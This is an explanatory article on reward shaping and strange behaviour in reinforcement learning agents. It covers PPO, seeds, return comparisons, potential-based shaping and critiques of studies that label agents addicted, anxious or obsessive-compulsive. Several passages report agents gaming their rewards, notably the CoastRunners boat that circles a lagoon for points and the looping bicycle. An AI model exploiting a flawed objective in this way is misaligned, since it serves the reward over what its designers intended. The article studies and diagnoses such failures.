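# Reward shaping and persistent abnormal behaviour in reinforcement learning agents

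## Reinforcement learning, PPO and three reasons an agent behaves strangely

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, and it is the training algorithm's only measure of success. Designers often alter the reward to make learning easier or to encourage a particular behaviour, and the agents sometimes end up circling, hiding along a wall, freezing or repeating one action. Some researchers compare these patterns to anxiety, compulsion or addiction. But an agent can also circle because its training went badly or because it is in a situation it never learned to handle, and an observer who sees only the circling cannot tell which of these causes is responsible.

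### A five-by-five grid

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary. Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, describes a teaching program with a 25-cell grid. The agent starts in the top-left cell and has to reach a goal in the bottom-right. Its *state* is the cell it occupies, and its *actions* are single steps up, down, left and right. Two cells are walls and two are pits. Reaching the goal earns a reward of +10, falling into a pit earns −10, and every other step earns −0.1. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) notes that small step penalties are a common way to get an agent to its goal faster. An *episode* is one attempt, from the start until the agent reaches the goal or a pit.

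The shortest route to the goal takes eight steps. The first seven earn −0.1 each and the last earns +10, for a total of 9.3. The total reward over an episode is called the *return*, though most algorithms give later rewards less weight, by an amount set by the *discount factor*. At 0.95, Jueng's default, a reward one step later counts for 95% of its face value and a reward two steps later for about 90%, so the shortest route is worth 6.38 from the start. At a discount factor of 0, only the immediate reward counts. Jueng's agent never solved the grid under that setting, because the +10 at the end had no influence on the steps that led there.

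The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose its next action. Jueng's agent uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated value for every action in every cell. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally picks one at random. These random picks, called exploration, let the agent discover what lies off its usual path. A table works for 25 cells, but a world with moving obstacles, or one the agent sees through a camera, has far too many states to list, so researchers replace the table with a neural network.

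### How PPO changes a policy

Most of the agents that researchers have described as anxious or compulsive learned through Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an algorithm that improves a policy in small, limited steps. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it. PPO usually trains two networks, or one network with two outputs. The *actor* is the policy, which turns the current state into a probability for each action. The *critic* estimates the return that the agent can expect from that state. After the actor has run for a batch of steps, the algorithm subtracts the critic's estimate from the return that followed each action to get the action's *advantage*. Training makes an action more probable in that state if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. For example, if the critic's estimate was 6 and the action led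 to a return of 7, the advantage is +1, so the action becomes more probable.

The difficulty is how far to go on the strength of one batch, since a large jump can wreck a policy that was working. PPO keeps track of the ratio $r$ between an action's probability under the new policy and its probability under the old one. An action that had probability 0.4 and now has 0.6 has a ratio of 1.5. The algorithm then maximises the average, over the batch, of

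$$\min\big(r A,\ \mathrm{clip}(r,\ 1-\epsilon,\ 1+\epsilon)\, A\big)$$

where $A$ is the advantage and $\epsilon$ the clip setting. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clip function replaces any ratio above 1.2 with 1.2 and any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8.

If the ratio is 1.5 and the advantage is +1, the unclipped term is 1.5 and the clipped term is 1.2, so the objective takes the smaller value, 1.2. Raising the action's probability further leaves the value at 1.2, so this sample no longer pushes the probability up. If the advantage is −1, the terms are −1.5 and −1.2. The smaller is −1.5, so the clip has no effect, and an action that turned out badly but has become more probable still gets its full correction. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with a clip of 0.2 and −0.39 with no clipping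 or other limit.

Two further settings affect whether an agent keeps trying new things. Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability. With three actions at one third each it is 1.10, and with one action at 98% and the others at 1% it is 0.11. The *entropy bonus* adds a small multiple of this quantity to the objective, which discourages the policy from settling on a single action. If the multiple is too small, the agent may settle before it finds the goal, and if it is too large, the agent keeps acting partly at random. The *learning rate* is the size of each update. In Jueng's grid, the agent learned slowly at a low rate and was erratic early on at a high one, but it eventually found the best route at every rate tried. Jueng warns teachers not to conclude from such a small grid that the settings hardly matter.

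### Why one run proves little

Training depends on random numbers, which set the network's initial weights and decide which actions the agent samples. The *seed* is the starting point of that random sequence. *GzDRL* (2026), which presents training software for the robot simulator Gazebo, reports the effect of changing only the seed on a hovering task. Five training runs with the same seed produced identical policies, each with a final return of 18.43. Five runs with different seeds had an average final return of 18.08, with a standard deviation of 1.27.

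Researchers therefore train agents with several seeds and report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that, over many repetitions of the experiment, 95% of such ranges would contain the true average. By the usual formula, the spread in *GzDRL* gives an interval of about 1.6 either side of the mean for five seeds and about 0.9 for ten. Even these intervals can understate the uncertainty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten runs of one algorithm on a simulated running robot, identical except for the seed. When the runs were split into two groups of five, their learning curves differed significantly (p = 0.0016), as if the groups had used different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that all the deep reinforcement learning papers reviewed in the 2017 paper had used five seeds or fewer. If a single agent hides in a corner, the cause may therefore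 be its reward or only its seed.

### An agent that spins in a corner

An agent that can turn left, turn right or move forward may go to a corner of its grid and turn on the spot until time runs out. In *Appraisal-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization*, Prasad, Jacob and Ahamed (2024) trained an agent that did roughly this and likened it to a person with an anxiety disorder. Such clinical labels are "computational analogies, not clinical equivalences", as Prasad (2026) writes in *A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents*.

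The 2024 agent had learned under a shaped reward. Reward shaping adds terms to a task's own reward during training to steer what the agent learns. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, write the shaped reward as the true reward plus a shaping reward. They warn that this addition can change which policy is best, which a restricted form called potential-based shaping avoids.

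An agent may spin because spinning earns the most reward. Suppose the designers add a penalty of 0.1 for every step on which an obstacle is in view, and the goal, worth 1, lies twelve steps away across a crowded floor. Without discounting, crossing earns 1 − 12 × 0.1 = −0.2. An agent that turns back and forth between the two walls of its corner sees no obstacles and earns 0. Training has worked in the sense that the agent found the policy that earns the most. The spinning is an *induced trait*, a stable pattern produced by a specific, known change to the training. With a penalty of 0.01, crossing earns 0.88, and a well-trained agent should cross. When nobody intended the result, it is usually called reward hacking. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as often a matter of "the agent optimizing the objective exactly as specified". Knox and colleagues dislike the term because it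 implies that the agent is at fault when the flaw is in the reward.

An agent can also behave strangely because training got stuck and it never found a good policy for the reward it had, which is a *learning failure*. Prasad saw one in 2026 in an agent whose reward had no added terms. With two common PPO settings, a learning rate of 0.00025 and an entropy weight of 0.01, the agent rotated in place among moving obstacles until the episode timed out. A plausible explanation is that moving forward mostly ends in a collision early in training, so its advantage is negative and its probability shrinks, while turning never causes a collision. The agent would then soon hardly move forward, and so would never reach the goal that makes moving worthwhile. Prasad searched a small set of alternatives and chose a learning rate of 0.001 and an entropy weight of 0.03. Prasad reports that these settings solved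 all four hazard environments, but the paper's table of controls still shows only 30% success for the unshaped agent among the moving obstacles.

The remaining possibility is a *generalisation failure*, in which the agent does well where it was trained and badly somewhere else. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, distinguish two kinds. An agent trained in an open grid and then placed in a maze may lose its skill and respond to the unfamiliar views with useless turns. An agent whose goal was always in the same corner during training may instead steer expertly to that corner after the goal has moved, and stay there. This second failure, in which the agent keeps its skill but pursues the wrong thing, is *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that it can happen even when the reward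 is correct. To check for either kind, one can put the agent back in its training environment. If it still spins there, the new surroundings are not the cause.

### The return comparison

That check leaves open whether the spinning earns a higher return than the ordinary solution or the training got stuck. Calculating both returns with the discount factor and reward used in training, including every added reward term, can settle it. If the odd behaviour earns more, the reward explains it. If it earns less, the agent missed something better. Knox and colleagues recommend a version that needs only a recording of what the agent did. It involves estimating the return of the recorded behaviour, changing the recording just enough to remove the undesirable part, and estimating the return again.

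Jueng's grid shows why the calculation is worth the trouble. Change the reward for falling into a pit from −10 to +5, train ten agents with ten seeds, and all ten head for a pit. It looks like reward hacking. But the nearest pit is four steps from the start, so the route is worth

$$5 \times 0.95^3 - 0.1\,(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2) \approx 4.0$$

and the route to the goal is still worth 6.38. The agents are losing about 2.4 by the very reward on which they trained. The pit is close and ends the episode, so they seldom get far enough to discover what the goal pays. Now raise the pit reward to +20. All ten agents head for a pit again, and this time they are right to: the pit route is worth 16.86. The two routes break even at a pit reward of 7.774. Jueng admits to having first misread the +5 case as reward hacking.

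The discount factor is easy to overlook, but omitting it can reverse the conclusion about the agent's behaviour. With a pit reward of 8.5, the undiscounted reward totals are 8.2 for the pit and 9.3 for the goal, so seeking the pit looks like a learning failure. With a discount factor of 0.95, the totals are 7.0 for the pit and 6.38 for the goal, so the pit is the better choice.

In a world of 25 cells, value iteration finds the best possible policy exactly, so comparing the odd behaviour with that policy settles whether the behaviour is optimal. In larger worlds nobody can compute that policy, and researchers have to compare the odd behaviour with whatever alternatives they can think of. Finding an alternative with a higher return shows that training missed a better policy, but failing to find one does not prove that the odd behaviour is optimal.

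The same arithmetic can also test a reward function before any agent has trained on it. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for self-driving cars and compared a drive that crashes halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. They left out discounting because they were judging the task, not an agent. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1 for this kind of check. The score measures how closely the ordering of pairs of behaviours by return, under a given reward function and discount factor, agrees with people's preferences.

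Comparing returns cannot rule out the added reward as a cause of the behaviour. In the +5 case, the pit-seeking is a learning failure, but the change to the reward caused it. Penalties can also cause learning failures by discouraging exploration. Knox and colleagues discuss the concern that a heavy collision penalty, applied while a car still drives badly, will teach it to stay parked. They suggest starting with a light penalty and increasing it as the driving improves.

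Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) measured the effect directly in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*. Their agents had to find an invisible path across a grid, and each step off the path sent them back. Reaching the end gave a reward of 1. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path, which leaves the best policy unchanged because an agent that knows the path never incurs it. Without the penalty, five kinds of network with a memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. With it, all five fell to zero over ten seeds each, as did a sixth without memory, and the agents ended up standing still. Comparing returns would correctly identify this as a learning failure, since walking the path earns far more than standing still, but the failure was also caused by a penalty less than one hundredth the size of the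 reward. When the researchers kept the penalty and added a bonus for reaching unfamiliar positions, the five networks with a memory found the path again, in 13% to 59% of episodes.

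## A bicycle, a racing boat and a snake: early rewards that paid for the wrong behaviour

The small penalty that left Malegaonkar's agents standing still did not change which policy was best, but other added rewards do. The classic case is *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a simulated bicycle upright and also ride it to a particular place 1,000 metres away, with no set route. The agent learned with Sarsa(λ), a close relative of Q-learning that passes part of the credit for each reward back to earlier steps.

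An untrained agent riding a bicycle falls over long before it has covered a kilometre, so it would have almost nothing to learn from if it were rewarded only for reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore used shaping, an idea from behavioural psychology, and rewarded progress towards the goal. The agent learned to ride in a loop. It earned a reward on the part of each lap that took it nearer to the goal and received no penalty on the part that took it away, so every lap increased its total reward.

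Randløv and Alstrøm did get their bicycle to the distant target, using one neural network for balance and another for steering. Learning to ride by reinforcement learning was still slow. In *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, Cook (2004) mentions an earlier attempt that took 1,700 practice rides and still could not hold a straight line. About twenty years after the original bicycle experiment, other researchers used newer algorithms to train a single agent that balanced and steered to its target without any shaping. Better training can fix a wobble, but it would only have made the 1998 agent's loop more reliable, because riding the loop earned reward.

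### The loop in numbers

A bicycle on a straight track, where it can only step forwards or backwards, is enough to show the size of the problem. Put the goal ten steps from the start. Reaching it earns 1 and ends the episode. Now add a bonus of 0.1 for each step towards the goal, with no charge for stepping back, and use a discount factor of 0.99. An agent that steps forwards and backwards for ever collects the bonus on every second step, which is worth

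$$0.1\,(1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots) = \frac{0.1}{1 - 0.99^2} \approx 5.03$$

Riding straight to the goal earns ten bonuses, worth 0.96 after discounting, and then the goal's own reward, worth 0.91 because it arrives on the tenth step. The total is 1.87, much less than the loop earns. Even a single detour increases the total, because one step forwards and one back earns 0.1, while delaying everything else by two steps reduces its value by about 2% of 1.87, or 0.04.

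An agent that loops at the start has not found the best policy. It could earn 5.41 by riding to the last position before the goal and looping there, since it would collect nine bonuses on the way. The reward therefore explains why a well-trained agent never finishes, but not why it would loop at the start, which would depend on what it happened to discover first.

The obvious fix is to subtract 0.1 from the reward for every step back. This cuts the value of the loop from 5.03 to 0.05. Some value remains because the penalty always comes one step after the bonus and so counts 1% less. This remaining value is harmless on this track, but there is a way to remove such distortions altogether.

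### Potential-based shaping

A year after the bicycle, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe in every environment. The designer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*. A step from $s$ to the next state $s'$ then earns an added reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Their theorem is that every policy that is best with this addition is also best without it, and the other way round. The potential can be any function of the state. A natural choice is one that rises as the agent gets nearer to the goal, and Ng and colleagues show how to build potentials from distances and from subgoals.

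The proof consists mostly of adding up. Suppose the agent passes through the states $s_0, s_1, s_2, s_3$ and so on. With each step's added reward discounted in the usual way, the sum begins

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \gamma^2[\gamma\Phi(s_3) - \Phi(s_2)] + \dots$$

The first bracket contributes $+\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second contributes $-\gamma\Phi(s_1)$, so they cancel. The terms in $\Phi(s_2)$ cancel in the same way, and so does every potential between the first state and the last. After $T$ steps only two terms remain:

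$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If the path is infinite, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent is in $s_0$ before it chooses anything, so no policy can change this amount. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged. This is true for each path, so it is also true for the average over paths in a random environment.

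On the straight track, let the potential be −0.1 times the distance to the goal, which makes it −1 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first step forwards earns 0.99 × (−0.9) + 1 = 0.109, and the step back earns 0.99 × (−1) + 0.9 = −0.09. Each round of the loop therefore still gains about 0.02, and endless rounds add up to 1 after discounting. The straight ride also collects exactly 1 in added rewards, so these rewards don't favour the loop. The loop totals 1.00 and the ride to the goal 1.91, and the difference of 0.91 is the value of the goal itself.

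| Added reward on the track | Looping for ever | Straight to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.91 |
| Bonus for steps forwards | 5.03 | 1.87 |
| Bonus forwards, equal charge for steps back | 0.05 | 1.87 |
| Potential-based | 1.00 | 1.91 |

The proof requires the discount factor in $F$ to be the one used in training. If the designer leaves it out, the cancellation is only approximate, as in the third row of the table. The potential must also depend on the state alone and stay fixed during training, because the terms cancel only if $\Phi(s_1)$ has the same value when the agent arrives in $s_1$ and when it leaves.

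The easiest condition to miss is the one on terminal states. If an episode ends after $T$ steps, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains in the return and can differ between endings. Suppose an agent is one step from two exits. The first gives a reward of 1 and has a potential of 0, while the second gives a reward of 0.5 and has a potential of 2. The potential of the agent's current state affects both choices equally, so it can be ignored. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the first exit then gives a shaped return of 1 and the second gives 0.5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.48, so the worse exit scores higher. Setting the potential of every terminal state to zero prevents this.

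The formal definition does not include this requirement. In the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the formula applies to every state whenever $\gamma$ is below 1. In the mathematics, an agent that reaches a terminal state can stay there forever, earning $(\gamma - 1)\Phi$ at every step. The discounted sum of those rewards is $-\Phi$, which cancels the leftover term. Training software ends the episode at the terminal state, so the agent never receives those rewards.

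Setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode can produce rewards that look wrong. If the bicycle falls over at the start, where the potential is −1, the episode ends and the agent receives an added reward of 0.99 × 0 + 1 = +1. The added rewards on every other path from the start also total 1 after discounting, so the fall only delivers the same amount all at once. If a designer mistook this reward for an error and removed it, the shaping would punish falling by an amount that is not part of the task.

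Ng and colleagues also proved that, unless the designer knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding potential-based rewards or multiplying all rewards by a positive number may make a worse policy the best one. In the bicycle example, a bonus for progress alone adds up to a positive total on every lap, whereas, without discounting, potential-based rewards add up to zero around any closed loop. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known faults in shaped agents to rewards that lacked the potential-based form.

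### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the best policy, which an agent in training may never reach. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn by Q-learning or a similar method. The first receives potential-based rewards. The second receives none, but each of its initial value estimates has the state's potential added to it. Wiewiora proved that the two agents make the same updates throughout training if they have the same experience, and that their behaviour is indistinguishable for a broad class of policies. Potential-based shaping therefore works like a first guess about which states are good. It saves time if the guess is good, but a bad guess sends the agent to the wrong places until experience corrects it.

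If an agent circles after training with a correctly built potential, the shaping has not made circling the best policy. Either the original reward already favoured circling or the agent failed to learn the best policy. The shaping may still have caused that failure, because a high potential in a dead end acts like an overoptimistic estimate of the dead end's value.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem and makes its converse more precise by describing the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. A change that is unsafe in general can be safe in a particular environment. For example, the penalty in Malegaonkar's experiment is not potential-based, because an agent that steps off the path and returns to the start loses a little reward each time. The penalty still left the best policy unchanged,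 although the agents failed to learn it.

Most tests of potential-based shaping used grids and other small problems. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) compares it with ordinary shaping on a humanoid robot. Potential-based shaping made learning only marginally faster, but learning was much less sensitive to the size of the shaping terms. This fits the proof, in which the potential cancels whatever its size. An ordinary bonus may be harmless at one size and change the best policy at another. On the straight track, for instance, a bonus of 0.01 for each step forwards makes the loop worth only 0.50, less than the 1.01 for riding to the goal.

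More than twenty years after the theorem, Knox and colleagues ran eight simple checks on published rewards for self-driving cars and still found flaws in nearly all of them.

### CoastRunners

The best-known case of an agent going round in circles involved no added bonus. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the aim is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points only for hitting targets laid out along the course, not for progress around it. OpenAI used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing.

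The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

OpenAI also states that the loop scored higher than the agent could have by completing the course normally. This is in effect a comparison of returns, although it uses the game's score and leaves out discounting. The agent was playing well for the reward it had, since the higher score and the precise timing together make a learning failure very unlikely.

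DeepMind (2020) classes the targets as a shaping reward that was not potential-based and so changed the best policy. This description is fair if finishing the race is the true task and the targets guide the player along the route. But the score was the agent's only reward, so there was no finishing reward for the targets to distort. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged for whatever reward it is added to, so adding it to the score would have left the lagoon as attractive as before. OpenAI instead proposed ways to get closer to the intended goal, such as human demonstrations, human feedback on the agent's play, and experience of many other racing games in which finishing matters.

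### Redish's model of addiction

The bicycle and boat agents learned the wrong behaviour by accident, but Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018) set out to produce such behaviour in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They studied *wireheading*, in which an agent pursues reward in ways that work against the system's long-term aims. Yampolskiy had argued earlier that drug addiction is a human form of wireheading, so they adapted the neuroscientist A. David Redish's 2004 model of addiction to the game of Snake.

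Redish's model starts from ordinary learning by prediction. The learner keeps an estimate $V(s)$ of how much reward will follow from each state. When it moves from $s$ to $s'$ and receives the reward $R(s')$, it calculates a prediction error,

$$\delta = \gamma\,[R(s') + V(s')] - V(s)$$

and adds a fraction of this error to $V(s)$. Suppose that a state always leads to a reward of 1 and nothing afterwards, that there is no discounting, and that the learner adds half of each error. Its estimate goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.75 and 0.875, and settles at 1. The error shrinks to zero as the reward becomes predictable.

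Many neuroscientists believe that dopamine carries this error signal in the brain. Cocaine and many other addictive drugs raise dopamine levels directly, and Redish hypothesised that the learner cannot cancel this increase by predicting it. If the drug in the example keeps the error from ever falling below 0.2, every dose adds at least 0.1 to the estimate, however high it already is. After a hundred doses the estimate is above 10, although the reward is still only 1. A learner that chooses by these estimates will eventually choose the drug over almost anything else.

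### The snake and the drug

In Snake, the player steers a constantly moving snake around a grid to eat seeds that appear in random places. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends when the snake hits a wall or itself. Behzadan and colleagues added a second item, the drug. Eating it earned $k$ times the reward for a seed and made the snake $u$ cells longer. The board always held one seed and one drug.

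Unlike the drug in Redish's model, this one gives an ordinary reward, larger than a seed's, that Q-learning can learn to predict correctly. Nothing keeps the prediction error above zero, so the estimates cannot grow without limit. The drug gives a large reward at once but makes the game harder later, because it lengthens the snake and leaves it less room. Behzadan and colleagues accordingly defined addictive behaviour as the compulsive pursuit of short-term reward at the expense of the total over the whole game.

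They then derived two conditions. The first should make the drug attractive. Imagine a snake that can eat either a drug or a seed on its next move. Write $r$ for the reward for a seed, $V_d$ for the value of the position after the drug and $V_s$ for the value after the seed. The snake prefers the drug if

$$k r + \gamma V_d > r + \gamma V_s, \quad\text{that is,}\quad (k-1)\,r > \gamma\,(V_s - V_d)$$

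On a board of $n \times n$ cells with a snake of initial length $L_0$, there is room for at most $n^2 - L_0$ seeds, so $V_s$ cannot exceed $r(n^2 - L_0)$. The value $V_d$ cannot fall below zero. The drug is therefore certain to win if

$$\frac{k-1}{\gamma} > n^2 - L_0$$

The second condition, $k/u < 1$, makes the drug a bad choice in the long run because filling the board with drugs then earns less than filling it with seeds.

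The experiments used an 8 × 8 board, a snake of four cells, a reward of 20 for each seed and a discount factor of 0.9. In the baseline, the drug gave no reward and no growth. In the second experiment, $k$ was 1.5 and $u$ was 4. In the third, $k$ was 6 and $u$ was 8, values that Behzadan and colleagues say they chose to satisfy both conditions. They trained each kind of agent 20 times, for up to 22,000 iterations, and ran 100 tests of each.

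The third experiment satisfies the second condition, since 6/8 is less than 1, but not the first. The left side of the first condition is (6 − 1)/0.9, or about 5.6, and the right side is 64 − 4 = 60. To meet it with a discount factor of 0.9, $k$ would have to be more than 55. The second condition would then require the drug to add more than 55 cells to the snake, which is nearly all the free space on the board. Keeping $k$ at 6 would require a discount factor below 0.084, and the agent would then give little weight to rewards beyond its next move.

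The drug could have been attractive even if this condition was not met, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. It is also far stricter than it needs to be, because its upper limit for $V_s$ ignores discounting. Two random cells on an 8 × 8 board are a little over five steps apart on average. If the snake's own body never gets in the way, a lifetime of eating only seeds is worth about 1.6 seeds with a discount factor of 0.9. A single drug at a typical distance is worth about 3.9 seeds when $k$ is 6. Under the reward used in training, one drug is therefore worth more than a lifetime of seeds, even if the snake dies immediately after eating it.

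Behzadan and colleagues give an objective for the game that has no discounting. By that measure, the seeds are better, since a board full of seeds is worth 60 and a board full of drugs only about 45. The supposed addiction arises because the agent learns with a discount factor of 0.9 but the researchers judge it without one. A well-trained agent in the third experiment should have eaten drugs at nearly every opportunity.

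The agents did not do this. In both experiments with an active drug, they ate only slightly more drugs than seeds, a difference Behzadan and colleagues describe as not significant. The proportions were also similar in the two experiments, although the drug was worth 1.5 seeds in one and 6 in the other. An agent that headed for whichever item was nearer would produce much the same result.

The scores also suggest poor play, since the baseline agents earned more in total than either group with active drugs. In the third experiment, one drug and one seed together were worth seven seeds. Those agents ate the two in nearly equal numbers, so the baseline agents must have eaten at least seven seeds for every such pair. Behzadan and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may have been stuck in a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves even though much better ones exist, and that more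 exploration could solve the problem. In that case the agents had failed to learn a better policy and were not addicted in the sense of the definition.

The learning method makes this plausible. The agents kept their estimates in a table, as in Jueng's 25-cell grid. A four-cell snake fits on an 8 × 8 board in 1,560 ways, and the two items can then occupy the free cells in 3,540 ways, giving about 5.5 million positions before the snake has eaten anything. Training could probably visit only a fraction of them. A table that described the board more coarsely would be quicker to fill, but it might leave out the parts of the body that a long snake has to avoid. The paper does not specify what its table recorded.

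### What would have settled it

The researchers could easily have compared returns by writing a simple rule that steers the snake to the drug whenever it safely can, running it on the board from the third experiment, and calculating its return with the discount factor of 0.9. If the rule's return was higher than the trained agents', as the estimate above suggests it would be, the agents had missed a better policy. A second rule that makes the snake eat only seeds would show whether the drug was the better choice under the training reward. On a 4 × 4 board with a smaller drug, value iteration could find the best policy exactly.

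The experiment also needs other controls besides the baseline, whose drug gives neither reward nor growth, while the active drugs give both. Extra growth alone makes the game harder and could lower the scores even if the agents did not seek the extra reward. Testing a drug that adds eight cells and gives no reward would measure that effect. Testing another that gives six times the reward of a seed and adds only one cell would show whether the agents could learn to prefer the item with the higher reward. If they still ate equal numbers of both, the training would be at fault.

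It would also help to vary the drug's reward while keeping its growth fixed. Behzadan and colleagues changed both between their second and third experiments, so the similar consumption is hard to interpret. If the reward is driving the behaviour, the share of drugs should rise with $k$ when growth is held at eight cells. Another test is to train for longer with more exploration. In the third experiment, this should push a learning agent further towards the drug, because the discounted reward favours it. Prasad took up the idea again in 2026, with a drug tile in a grid world.

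## Two grid-world agents labelled anxious and obsessive-compulsive (2024)

In 2024, Prasad and colleagues trained agents under several altered rewards, watched how each one moved, and then looked for a disorder that the movement resembled. Behzadan and colleagues, by contrast, had defined addiction before they trained their snakes. One of Prasad's agents followed the edges of its room, which the team likened to obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). Another got stuck in corners, which they likened to an anxiety disorder. They did not claim that either agent had human-level emotions.

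### A room with moving obstacles

The agents learned in a room built with MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds for reinforcement learning. The grid is 10 cells wide, and an agent can turn left, turn right or move forward. It sees a 7 × 7 square of cells that extends ahead of it and three cells to either side, so it can lose sight of an object by turning.

The Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles*, the documentation for MiniGrid's standard room of this kind, gives the reward. Reaching the goal earns

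$$1 - 0.9 \times \frac{\text{steps taken}}{\text{step limit}}$$

so a fast win is worth nearly 1 and a win at the last moment 0.1. A collision with an obstacle costs 1 and ends the episode, and running out of time earns 0. Such a reward is called *sparse*, because every step before the last earns nothing.

Prasad and colleagues tested eleven agents in two rooms, GW-A and GW-B. Each room had five moving obstacles and a moving goal. They used the two rooms to judge how well the agents generalised. Ten of the eleven agents won less often in GW-B than in GW-A.

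### Six appraisals

In psychology, appraisal theory holds that emotions arise from how a person evaluates what an event means for their goals. Prasad and colleagues turned six such evaluations into numbers, which the program recalculates at every step and rescales to between 0 and 1.

| Appraisal | Formula | Meaning of the symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Motivational relevance (MR) | $1 - \frac{d-1}{18}$ | $d$: distance to the goal along rows and columns |
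| Goal congruence (GC) | $1 - \frac{e}{\sqrt{3^2+7^2}}$ | $e$: straight-line distance to the goal |
| Coping potential (CP) | $1 - \frac{k}{n}$ | $k$: obstacles in view; $n$: all obstacles |
| Certainty | $1 - \frac{H}{1+H}$ | $H$: entropy of the policy |
| Novelty | $\frac{K}{1+K}$ | $K$: divergence between the policy and an even spread over the actions |
| Anticipation | $1 - (R - \hat{R})$ | $R$: reward received; $\hat{R}$: reward that a small network predicted |

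The first two both measure closeness to the goal. With five obstacles in the room, each one that comes into view lowers coping potential by 0.2.

The psychological names can mislead. For example, certainty and novelty both rise as the policy favours one action more strongly, although novelty is supposed to measure unfamiliarity. A policy that gives each of the three actions the same probability has a certainty of 0.48 and a novelty of 0. If it gives one action 98% and the others 1% each, its certainty is 0.90 and its novelty 0.66.

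Prasad and colleagues call their algorithm appraisal-guided PPO. A convolutional network turns the agent's view into 6,400 numbers. The actor receives only these numbers, while the critic also receives the six appraisals. The critic therefore receives the distance to the goal even when the goal is out of view. This can help training by making the critic's estimates more accurate.

To check that any benefit came from the appraisals, the researchers also trained an agent whose critic received random noise. Neither this agent nor the appraisal agent had a shaped reward. In GW-A, the appraisal agent won 84% of the time and the noise agent 83%. In GW-B, the appraisal agent won 88% of the time and the noise agent 64%.

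### Penalties for keeping away and for coming close

The other eight agents had both the appraisals and a shaped reward. Five of the shaping versions, RSv1 to RSv5, subtract a small penalty at each step when the agent's situation is poor. RSv1 penalises low motivational relevance, RSv2 low coping potential and RSv3 low goal congruence. RSv4 combines the two goal appraisals, and RSv5 uses all three:

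$$r - 0.01\,\big[(1-\mathrm{MR}) + (1-\mathrm{CP}) + (1-\mathrm{GC})\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward from the environment. All five push the agent towards the goal, away from visible obstacles, or both. RSv6 reverses every sign and makes the weight ten times larger, which gives $r - 0.1\,(\mathrm{MR} + \mathrm{CP} + \mathrm{GC})$.

The two labelled agents learned under RSv7:

$$r - \epsilon\,(1-\mathrm{CP}) - 0.1\,(\mathrm{MR} + \mathrm{GC})$$

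In version A, $\epsilon$ is 0.01, and in version B it is 0.1. This weight on visible obstacles is the only difference between them.

The last term of the formula penalises closeness to the goal. An agent one step from the goal loses about 0.19 per step, compared with about 0.03 in the opposite corner of the room. RSv7-B loses only 0.1 for having all five obstacles in view. An agent trained this way may keep away from the goal for a reason unrelated to threats. None of the versions has the potential-based form, so any of them can change which policy is best.

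Testing whether fear of obstacles alone produces hiding would need an agent penalised heavily for visible obstacles but not for closeness to the goal. RSv2 is the closest, but its penalty weight is only 0.01, and it won 83% of its games in GW-A and 74% in GW-B. In the 2026 follow-up, Prasad dropped the goal penalty from the anxiety condition.

### Along the edges and into the corners

Prasad and colleagues put the two RSv7 agents in a modified GW-A with a stationary goal and five obstacles to look at the behaviour more closely. RSv7-A left the centre of the room and followed the edges anticlockwise, mostly by moving forward and turning left. When the goal came into view, it went straight to it. The researchers compared the laps to rituals and described them as sequences of actions that did not contribute to the goal.

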